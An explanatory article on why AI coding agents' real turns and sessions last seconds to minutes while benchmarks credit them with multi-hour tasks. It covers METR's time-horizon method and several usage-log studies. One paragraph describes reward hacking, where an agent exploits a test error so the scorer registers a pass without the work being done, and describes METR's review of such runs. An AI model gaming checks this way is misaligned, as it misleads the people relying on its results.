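# Why real sessions with AI coding agents are much shorter than the tasks the agents complete in tests

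## What does it mean that an agent can complete a task of many hours?

AI coding agents are language models that write, run and repair software largely on their own. In tests, the best agents complete software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, or close to a full working week by November 2026. In daily use, agents of the same kind typically work for under a minute before they stop, and only about one stretch of work in a thousand lasts nearly an hour.

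The length of a test task and the length of a real session time different things, even though both are given in hours and minutes. The vocabulary therefore matters more here than usual.

A *coding agent* works on software by calling tools in a loop. It reads a file, edits some code or runs a command, then uses the result to decide what to do next. Each read, edit or command is a *tool call*. A *turn* is all the work the agent does between one message from the user and the moment it stops, whether it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. A *session* is the whole conversation, made of one or more turns. Suppose a developer types "the login test fails, please fix it". The agent opens three files, changes one of them, runs the test again and reports that it passes. This is one turn, with five tool calls, and it takes 40 seconds. If the developer then asks for a second test, gets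 it and closes the window, the session had two turns.

*Human time* measures the size of a task by how long it would take a skilled person without AI. *Run time* is how long the agent works, by the clock. The login fix might have a human time of 15 minutes and a run time of 40 seconds. The long times reported from tests are human time, while the short ones from daily use are run time.

The best-known test figures come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR reports a *time horizon* for each model, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its estimates, explains that this is not how long an agent can work unattended, though many readers take it that way. METR does not publish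 run times because they depend heavily on which company hosts the model and how the agent is set up, but it says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon may therefore never have worked for twelve hours at a stretch.

### Timing the people, then running the agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has continued to use it while adding more tasks.

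The original suite had 170 tasks, which take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Of these, 66 are single steps that take between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from a minute to 30 hours. The other seven, from a set called RE-Bench, are research problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, with the aim of a thirty-fold improvement.

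Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The score is often pass or fail. When it is a matter of degree, such as how much faster the code runs, METR sets a threshold at human level and counts anything above it as a success.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts and worked 2,529 hours. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that suits quantities spread over a wide range. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. METR excludes failed attempts from the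 calculation, and nearly half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed (people succeeded in 286 of 558). For 21 tasks, Kwa and colleagues had no human timing and used their own estimates.

The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR combines each model with a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and runs the loop. It starts several independent runs per task, about eight in the 2025 paper and six in the current procedure. The agent works until it submits something or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each run counts as a success or a failure.

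That leaves a long table of human times and success rates, and a horizon has to come out of it somehow. METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln T50 − ln t)))

Here p(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task with human time t. T50, the 50% time horizon, is the human time at which that probability is one half, and b sets how steeply the probability falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so an increase from ten minutes to twenty is the same step as an increase from ten hours to twenty.

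Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so b × ln 5 must equal ln 4, which makes b about 0.86. On a 20-minute task, the ratio of T50 to t is 15 and the exponent is 0.86 × ln 15, or about 2.33, so the agent succeeds about 91% of the time. On a 10-hour task, it succeeds a little over a third of the time.

It is worth following the curve to the end that a cautious user would care about. This agent reaches 95% only on tasks of about ten minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about a minute and a half. The same agent can be a "five-hour agent" or a "ninety-second agent", depending on how much failure one is willing to put up with. (These are readings off a formula. METR declines to publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, very short ones at that, and a few broken tasks could spoil the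 result.)

### What a 50% chance amounts to

For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an essay on the same data, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, a year later, were much further apart, at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%.

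Whether an agent succeeds on a task about as long as its 50% horizon depends mostly on the particular task, so an agent that fails once often fails again on a retry. METR reports this pattern for GPT-5, whose horizon was then around 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

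Across the whole data set, repeated runs of one agent on one task usually all succeed or all fail. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of these sets of runs were unanimous. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve, about 60% would be. A second attempt therefore helps less than the curve suggests. Most tasks near an agent's horizon are ones it either can or cannot do, and the user can't tell which from the task's length.

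### The estimates, from five hours to a working week

In December 2025, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes, or nearly five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% threshold. The 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours. A month later METR changed its task suite, and *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the estimate to 320 minutes, with a narrower interval of roughly three to twelve hours.

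On 20 February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of a curve fit that pulls the parameters away from extreme values, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally but does take the broad increase seriously. In January Cotra had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, but by early March already found that much too conservative.

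On 8 May METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The result is best read as 16 hours or more, with no useful estimate of how much more.

METR released a suite of longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models,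 including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

That doubling time, around 110 days, is much shorter than METR's first estimate. Kwa and colleagues calculated 207 days, or about seven months, for the years 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR calculated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, and the new figure falls between those two. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Going from 5 hours 20 minutes in the winter of 2025–26 to about 40 hours in November 2026 takes just under three doublings in ten or eleven months, or three and a half to four months each. That calculation is weak evidence, though, because the two task lengths come from different sets of tasks.

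The trend is the more reliable part of METR's results. If a suite contains easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the growth from one model to the next barely changes. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say they are more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon. A re-analysis from late November reached the same conclusion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons changed much more, as the next few paragraphs show. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

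### How firm is the long end?

The slope does little to explain why real sessions are short. The level matters more, but the evidence is thinnest on whether agents today can really do tasks of twelve or forty hours.

The January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, and 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31, and the durations of the other 26 are estimates. Estimates are less common across the whole suite, but Nguyen and Fithian still count 29% of tasks that lacked valid human timings and used an expert's estimate instead. The November suite includes much longer tasks, and Faisal reports that its human times are mostly estimates too. Measured times are scarce because timing several professionals on a one-week task costs several weeks of pay. If half of them fail, as people did on the longer tasks in 2025, half the money goes to attempts that don't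 count toward the average.

ErnestScribbler found that the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another. For Opus 4.6, that would put the 12-hour horizon anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR suspects that its human times are too long for an expert who knows the project, because its contractors start every task unfamiliar with the project.

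Strong models also pose a statistical problem. Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires many tasks that it completes and many that it fails. By early 2026 the best agents completed most of METR's tasks, and Cotra calls the benchmark "nearly saturated". With only a few long tasks left that the agents fail, one or two results shift the estimate by many hours, and the upper end of the interval rises to 66 hours. Adding tasks narrows the interval. When METR went from 14 long tasks to 31, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

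A run scored as a success may not be a real one. A program does the scoring, and an agent may find a way to make it register a pass without doing the job, for instance by exploiting an error in the test. This is usually called *reward hacking*. METR looks for it in every evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR also removed 15 tasks and revised 53 for the January suite, generally because a description was confusing, the scorer had errors or the task was easy to hack. The published horizon therefore depends partly on human judgement about which successes to count. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of such decisions about the longest ones can change the horizon a great deal.

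The choice of tasks also affects shorter horizons. Between the old suite and the new one, the horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. METR attributes most of such shifts to the new tasks and to chance, and a small share to its new testing software. On the old tasks alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 minutes under one testing system and 164 under the other. All these revisions stayed within or close to the published intervals, which mostly shows how wide the intervals are. A horizon depends on the scaffold and the set of tasks as well as the model.

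### Does a longer task mean a harder task?

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, challenged a deeper assumption behind METR's curve, which is that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. If that holds, a tenfold increase in the horizon means the same amount of progress from any starting point.

To test this, they took METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models and estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results. They used item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question is rated harder if only the best students answer it correctly, and students are rated higher for answering harder questions. They then fitted the relation between human time and difficulty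 with a curve that could take any rising shape, whereas METR had used a straight line.

Tasks barely get harder as the time a human needs for them rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Below and above that range, difficulty rises more or less as METR assumed. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to thirty has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from thirty minutes to five hours, although both horizons grow tenfold.

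Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bent curve is really better or just more flexible by leaving data out. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, then repeated this with each group left out in turn. Their two models predicted better than the straight-line version on all twelve of their measures. That version was a variant of METR's method that already beats the original on eleven of the twelve. Much of the gain comes from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, because those horizons fall on the shelf.

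The estimates in hours do not change much for today's agents, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. But the interpretation of short tasks does change. For the invented agent from earlier, the straight-line formula gives a success rate of 98% at three minutes and 88% at thirty. If difficulty is flat over that range, the agent is nearly as likely to complete the thirty-minute task as the three-minute one, and the time a person would need is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. A developer who limits an agent to five-minute tasks out of caution, when half-hour tasks are available, may gain very little reliability.

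METR's old tasks end at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no prior reason for longer tasks to continue the same line. The curve could flatten again, which would make the step from 12 hours to a working week a smaller achievement than it looks, or steepen, which would make it a bigger one. It will be hard to tell which, because the human times are mostly estimates.

### What the test leaves out

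Besides these problems with measuring performance on METR's tasks, another issue is the kind of situation the tasks present.

In a test, the agent gets its instructions and works alone until it submits or runs out of budget. No user is there to answer questions, change their mind, get impatient or step in. An agent that stops early fails the test. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and attributed half of them to the agent abandoning the task too soon. In daily use, stopping only ends a turn, and it may be the best thing the agent can do if it needs to ask which of two databases the user meant. Because this kind of test rewards continuing to the end, it is bound to produce longer stretches of uninterrupted work than a conversation would.

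The test runs also have no real consequences. If an agent deletes the wrong directory, METR records one failed run out of six, and no customer loses data. If the agent succeeds, no colleague has to review the code, approve it and maintain it for years. A 50% success rate is a good threshold for measuring agents, but it doesn't show whether anyone would delegate a day's work at those odds, especially if they would then have to check whether the agent had succeeded.

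METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with a success criterion that a program can check, because otherwise the comparison between people and agents would be unfair to both. Ordinary work depends on earlier conversations, knowledge of the code and things nobody wrote down. METR suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, which differs from what an experienced colleague could do in that time.

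To find out how much this tidiness matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, whether resources are limited and whether the problem is new. Among tasks of equal length, the agents did worse on the messier ones. They had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback on their progress or had to look for information that nobody had pointed them to. But performance improved over time about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones, so messiness doesn't seem to slow improvement, at least over the range that Kwa and colleagues could test. Even their messy tasks were scored automatically.

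The November 2026 update added tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress on evaluation design, where Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and every model a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. But there are only a few such tasks, and they are hard to convert into hours. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, told MIT Technology Review that work of this sort is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

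## How long do real coding sessions last?

In daily use, most turns last less than a minute, according to the agents' logs. These logs record the time of every message and tool call, so researchers can measure run times directly, whereas METR estimates how long many of its tasks would take a human. But researchers differ in when they start and stop timing, how they treat time spent waiting, and whose logs they have.

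### Single turns

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, from autumn 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent started working until it stopped, for whatever reason. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, a figure that had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. At the time of writing, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes (the 99.9th percentile).

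Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Faster models do the same work in less time, and one Anthropic model has a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly as the regular version. The agent can also split a job among *subagents*, helper agents that work at the same time, which shortens the turn without reducing the work. So the agent may do more work in a 45-second turn in one month than in another.

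Researchers outside the company can't inspect those logs, but a public dataset allows a rough check. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool from Entire.io. The tool works with eight coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. It saves each session's transcript in the project's repository, links it to the code the developer committed, and marks which lines the agent wrote. The researchers' software collects the transcripts from public GitHub repositories and removes personal details and passwords. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and about 2 million tool calls.

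Baumann and colleagues measured turn lengths only in the Claude Code sessions, which made up about 69% of the total. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and 90% of turns lasted less than a minute and a half. The 99.9th percentile across January to September 2026 was 55 minutes. If Claude Code's share of prompts is close to its share of sessions, only about 160 turns lasted longer than that, so a few unusual users could change this figure a lot.

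The sample is also unusual. It consists of early adopters of a new tool who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. It excludes companies' private code. It also excludes sessions whose output the developer threw away entirely, because the tool only publishes a log when it can attach it to a commit.

Baumann and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with Anthropic's, although their median is less than half as long. Different users and newer, faster models could both explain the difference. The way SWE-chat treats questions should have made its median longer, because a question the agent asks through a dedicated tool doesn't end the turn, whereas Anthropic counts a question as a stop.

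Automatic messages could also account for some of the difference between 20 and 45 seconds, but it is unclear whether they do. *TraceDance* (2026), which describes a system for building agent tests from usage logs, reports that Claude Code sessions average 7.8 inputs labeled "user", of which people wrote only 5.8. The scaffold sent the rest, such as system reminders. A researcher who counts a reminder as a new prompt splits one stretch of work into two shorter ones.

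Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* adds data from company users. Jellyfish sells software for measuring the productivity of engineering teams, and it combines its customers' Claude Code telemetry with their GitHub activity. It reports a median of 1 minute, a 95th percentile of 8 minutes, a 99th of 27 minutes and a 99.9th of 94 minutes. The chart labels these as session lengths, but the formula in the appendix applies to turns. The formula also adds one minute to every turn, so no turn can be recorded as shorter than a minute. The median shows that typical turns are short, but not whether they last 20 seconds or 45.

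The 94-minute figure needs more caution because Jellyfish's measure includes idle gaps. In a small sample of the longest runs, its researchers found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build to finish, and another that resumed every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output. Jellyfish also did not separate interactive use from automated runs, and it does not say how many turns it analysed.

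The most detailed timings come from a much smaller group of 43 developers. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released logs of 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from these developers' day-to-day work between September 2025 and June 2026. The median turn (a "request" in the paper's terms) lasted 38 seconds, the 90th percentile was 6.4 minutes and the 99th was 44 minutes. Turns of about 45 minutes were thus roughly ten times as common among these developers, who use agents for systems research, as among Claude Code users in general.

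According to SyFI Trace Atlas, the dataset's website, a request runs from the user's message to the agent's last output before the next request. This includes time spent waiting for tools, but not the time the user takes to read and reply. If the user sends a message while the agent is still working, the current request ends and a new one begins, so one stretch of work can appear as two shorter ones. Waiting for the user to approve a command also counts, though it seems to add little time. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared the total time around each tool call with the time the tool itself ran. The difference was 0.13 seconds at the median and 10 seconds at the 99th percentile, and they suspect that approvals cause some of the longer delays.

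### The typical turn and the average turn

In TraceLab, the median turn lasted 38.3 seconds, but the mean was 4.3 minutes, almost seven times as long. Agents therefore spent nearly all of their run time on turns longer than the median. The shorter half of turns accounted for at most about 7% of the total.

SWE-chat has the same pattern. Turns lasted 6.3 minutes on average when the user asked the agent to write or restructure code, and 3.5 minutes when the user asked it to explain or test code. But 90% of Claude Code turns end within a minute and a half, far less than either average, so a small number of very long turns must be pulling the averages up. The comparison is loose because the averages leave out several kinds of prompt.

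Many turns involve hardly any agent work. At least a quarter of the turns in TraceLab have no tool calls, and half have two or fewer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex logs, found that about 40% of turns in one week of June 2026 used no external tool. These turns are mostly conversation, in which the user asks something and the agent answers. Each exchange counts as one turn, the same as a two-hour database migration.

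A long turn can consist mostly of waiting for other programs. In TraceLab, tools took up about 60% of run time. The 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute made up 85% of tool time. The model's generation took less than 14 minutes in 99% of turns, while the 99th percentile for the whole turn was 44 minutes. An agent that starts a 40-minute test suite and then reports the result runs for more than 40 minutes, though it may have written only a few lines.

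### From turns to sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session has about four turns. Claude takes about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100.

A session can contain much more agent work than the three minutes you get by multiplying the median number of turns (four) by the median turn length (45 seconds). The median turn length doesn't reflect how long the longest turns are. For example, a session with three quick questions and one 40-minute job has a median turn of a few seconds but more than 40 minutes of run time.

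Other datasets agree fairly well on the number of actions per prompt. It is about 9 in SWE-chat and 10.8 in TraceLab. They disagree about the number of prompts per session:

- *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), which uses logs from JetBrains code editors, has roughly 14,000 user messages in 4,782 sessions, or about three per session.
- *TraceDance* has 5.8 for Claude Code, counting only what people wrote.
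- Zhu and colleagues have an average of 9.2.
- Baumann and colleagues have almost 13.

Some of this comes from using averages. The median session in TraceLab has a single request, but one in a hundred has 137 or more, and those few raise the average to 9.2. Also, some people open a new session for every job, while others keep one going for days.

The largest count of tool calls comes from GitHub Copilot. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a Microsoft analysis of 13.5 million sessions from one week in June 2026, which contained 774.7 million tool calls. That is an average of about 57 calls per session, between TraceLab's median of 25 and its mean of 101.

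Session lengths in hours and minutes vary even more than these counts, because they include time spent waiting for the user. The median session in TraceLab lasted 5.1 minutes, the mean was 8.2 hours, and the 99th percentile was 206 hours, more than eight days. Agents spent 92% of all session time waiting for a person, because developers left sessions open while they read the results, went to meetings or slept. When Zhu and colleagues capped each wait at one hour, the mean fell to 1.8 hours.

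The median session lasts five minutes, even though the median session has one turn and the median turn lasts only 38 seconds. This is possible because long sessions contribute more turns to the data. A session with 137 turns counts 137 times in the median turn length but only once in the median session length. Many of the turns are therefore short follow-ups from long conversations, while sessions with a single prompt tend to be bigger jobs, so neither median can be calculated from the other.

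In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) timed Claude Code sessions in their own research lab from the first model call to the last. The median session lasted 36 minutes, and sessions at the long end lasted more than 2.6 hours. The median is seven times TraceLab's, although both projects come from the University of Washington and both include the user's pauses. With samples this small, the results depend heavily on who takes part and what they are working on. Tiwari and colleagues also count each model call as a "turn", so a job that takes nine calls is nine turns in their paper but one in Anthropic's.

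### Run time per day

OpenAI's best-known figure uses yet another unit, hours of run time per user per day. Johnston and colleagues added up the run time of all Codex turns that began on a given day for each user. On 11 June 2026, the median total among OpenAI employees who used Codex that day was 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was recently about 71 hours per day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports more than 60 hours for the heaviest users.

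A day's total can reach 71 hours because the researchers add overlapping turns together. Three agents running almost around the clock would reach that total, as would nine agents running for an eight-hour working day. Running several agents at once is common inside OpenAI, where 28.6% of Codex users had five or more running simultaneously at some point in the week before 11 June. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never had two running at once. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports a similar split among its users. Of the most engaged, 86.6% had started a new agent chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile of engagement.

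The daily total measures how much agent work a person starts, but not how long an agent works before it stops. The 2.5 hours could be one unbroken run or 200 turns of 45 seconds. OpenAI's 71 hours is the agent time of one of the heaviest users over a whole day, summed over parallel agents, while Anthropic's 45 seconds is one ordinary turn. The first figure is more than 5,000 times the second, but that doesn't mean Codex works 5,000 times as long as Claude Code.

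Waiting time inflates this figure as well. Johnston and colleagues removed gaps of more than 30 minutes between responses, which usually meant that the agent was paused or waiting for the user, but a 25-minute wait would still count as run time. OpenAI's staff are also far from typical, since they have no usage limits. Daily run time outside the company is substantially lower.

The table keeps the three units apart.

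| Source | Logs | What the clock covers | Median | Long end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interactive Claude Code, autumn 2025 to February 2026 | One turn | About 45 seconds | 99.9th percentile: about 42 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code sessions of open-source developers, January to September 2026 | One turn | About 20 seconds | 90th: under 1.5 minutes; 99.9th: 55 minutes |
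| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code at client companies, spring 2026 | One turn, including idle gaps, with a minimum of 1 minute | 1 minute | 99th: 27 minutes; 99.9th: 94 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers, September 2025 to June 2026 | One turn | 38 seconds | 90th: 6.4 minutes; 99th: 44 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | The same logs | One session, including the user's pauses | 5.1 minutes | 90th: 5.9 hours; 99th: 206 hours |
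| Tiwari and colleagues | Claude Code in one research lab | One session, including the user's pauses | 36 minutes | Over 2.6 hours |
| Johnston and colleagues | Codex at OpenAI, June 2026 | All turns of one user in one day, added together | 2.5 hours | 99th: about 71 hours |

### Work that the figures miss

Most of these datasets cover a person who types a prompt and gets an answer. Agents also run without anyone watching, for instance when a script starts them every night. Anthropic excluded this non-interactive use, which it calls "a substantial share of activity", from its June report. Johnston and colleagues also left out turns that ran as part of a batch script. Such runs can be long because nobody is there to interrupt them or answer a question.

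Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* describes a scaffold that the company built to keep agents working on large projects until they finish. In a user forum post, *Share your experience with Long-running Agents*, Cursor says that early testers' agents commonly ran for hours or even days. Its examples are a new chat platform (36 hours), a mobile version of a web app (30 hours) and a rebuilt login and permissions system (25 hours). Cursor picked these cases to promote its product, so they show that such long runs happen but not how often.

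The turn lengths also leave out work done through the *API*, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Many firms build their own agents this way. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same piece of work, so its February study analysed API traffic one tool call at a time. Almost half of those calls were for software engineering. If a customer's agent works through the night on one job, Anthropic's records contain thousands of separate requests instead of one long run.

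The logs also split up work that a developer would regard as one job. Baumann and colleagues note that several sessions may contribute to the same commit, and that one session may span several commits. They could match sessions to committed lines unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases. A developer who builds a feature over a week may open fifteen sessions, and the dataset then has fifteen short records with nothing linking them.

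A turn is harder to define when agents start work by themselves. TraceDance also includes sessions of OpenClaw, an agent that receives scheduled "heartbeat" messages as well as requests from people. People wrote only 31% of its inputs. If no user message marks the beginning of a piece of work, researchers need another rule for where a turn starts.

Including unattended runs would probably raise the share of agent work that lasts an hour or more, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has published the data needed to estimate the increase. It would not change the medians for interactive use, which range from 20 to 45 seconds per turn in three sets of logs.

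## How much of the gap is a difference of units?

Anthropic compared METR's five-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 42 minutes of the longest turns in its own data. It warned that the two are "not directly comparable", because the first measures how long tasks take humans and the second measures how long the agent runs. It explained in a footnote that it made the comparison only for readers who knew METR's result and might wonder why Anthropic's figures were so much lower. It did not try to convert one measure into the other.

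A conversion needs one more number, which is how many times faster the agent works than a person. Neither Anthropic nor METR uses the formula below, and it is only a rough accounting:

run time of a turn = human time of the task requested × share done before the agent stops ÷ speed ratio

The speed ratio is the time a person needs for a piece of work divided by the agent's run time for the same work. At a ratio of 10, an agent needs 30 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours. At the same ratio, the median Claude Code turn of 45 seconds is equivalent to 7.5 minutes of human work.

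| Speed ratio | Run time of a five-hour task | Human work in a 45-second turn | Human work in a 42-minute turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 minutes | 2.25 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7 hours |
| 30 | 10 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 21 hours |

At a ratio of 3, a five-hour task would take longer than all but the rarest turns in Claude Code. At 30, it would take ten minutes, not far above the 90th percentile (6.4 minutes) for the 43 developers in TraceLab.

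The formula cannot separate the size of the request from the share the agent completed. If an agent runs for 45 seconds and does work that would take a person 7.5 minutes, it may have finished a small job, or it may have done the first fortieth of a five-hour job before stopping to ask a question.

### How much faster is an agent?

METR estimates that agents work several times faster than people, and attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions. Agents often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up in steps, and they need to look up less.

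*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks from several occupations, and its measurements fit this explanation. On the tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, or one for every 28 that a person took. These figures imply that each agent action took about three times as long as a human one.

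Those were 2025 agents, and many of the tasks were not programming. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tests whether agents can predict and control how long they work, gives run times for larger software jobs but no matching human times. Its preliminary study used ProgramBench, where the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way, without internet access. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say such a job could take a person hours or days. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average (range 10 to 177), and GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes (range 5 to 38).

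If the average job would take a person an eight-hour day, the speed ratios would be about 6 and 27. But the eight hours are a guess, and the agents did not finish the job. Their programs passed 65% and 60% of the hidden tests on average, and the missing part may well be the slowest to do. Among the next models, the faster one again scored lower. Opus 5 took a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about half an hour with 82%. Some of the apparent speed of OpenAI's models on these tasks comes from stopping earlier.

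Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group developed with METR, sets a similar task and includes at least a rough estimate of how long a person would take. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours, and the best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is between 6 and 49 times as long as the model took, and the range is wide entirely because the human time is uncertain. The model may also have seen gotree's source code in training, which would make its result look better than it should, though Epoch AI's checks suggest that memorisation does not explain most of the benchmark's results.

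On one of the largest MirrorCode tasks, an agent worked for 19 days, or 456 hours, without human intervention. Epoch AI thinks the most complex tasks would take an engineer months. If this one would take three months, or about 520 working hours, the engineer would work about as many hours as the agent did. The agent would still finish more than two months earlier, because it works nights and weekends.

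The ratio also depends on the model and its settings, even when the work is identical. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real user sessions, reports run times per task of 10.7 minutes for GPT-5.5, 23.3 for Opus 4.8 and 38.8 for GLM-5.1. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer's screen, Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1,291 seconds per task at low reasoning effort and 3,024 at high effort, and it succeeded on all five tasks at both settings. Run time also depends on the scaffold. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Claude Fable 5.1 in both Codex and Claude Code, and it took a median of 1.7 times as long in Codex.

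Ratios from successful runs make agents look faster than they are in ordinary use. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing biological images, the runs with the worst results took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 for those that scored at least half marks. Repeated failures can also turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Logs of daily use include all the time agents spend on failed attempts, even though it replaces no human work.

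Waiting for tools also lowers the ratio, because a test suite takes just as long whether a person or an agent starts it. Suppose that tools take up 60% of the agent's run time, as in TraceLab, that a person would wait equally long for them, and that the agent is 20 times as fast at everything else. The person would then take 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20, or 8.6, times as long as the agent overall. Long turns often include a lot of waiting, so the ratio is probably lower for them than for short turns.

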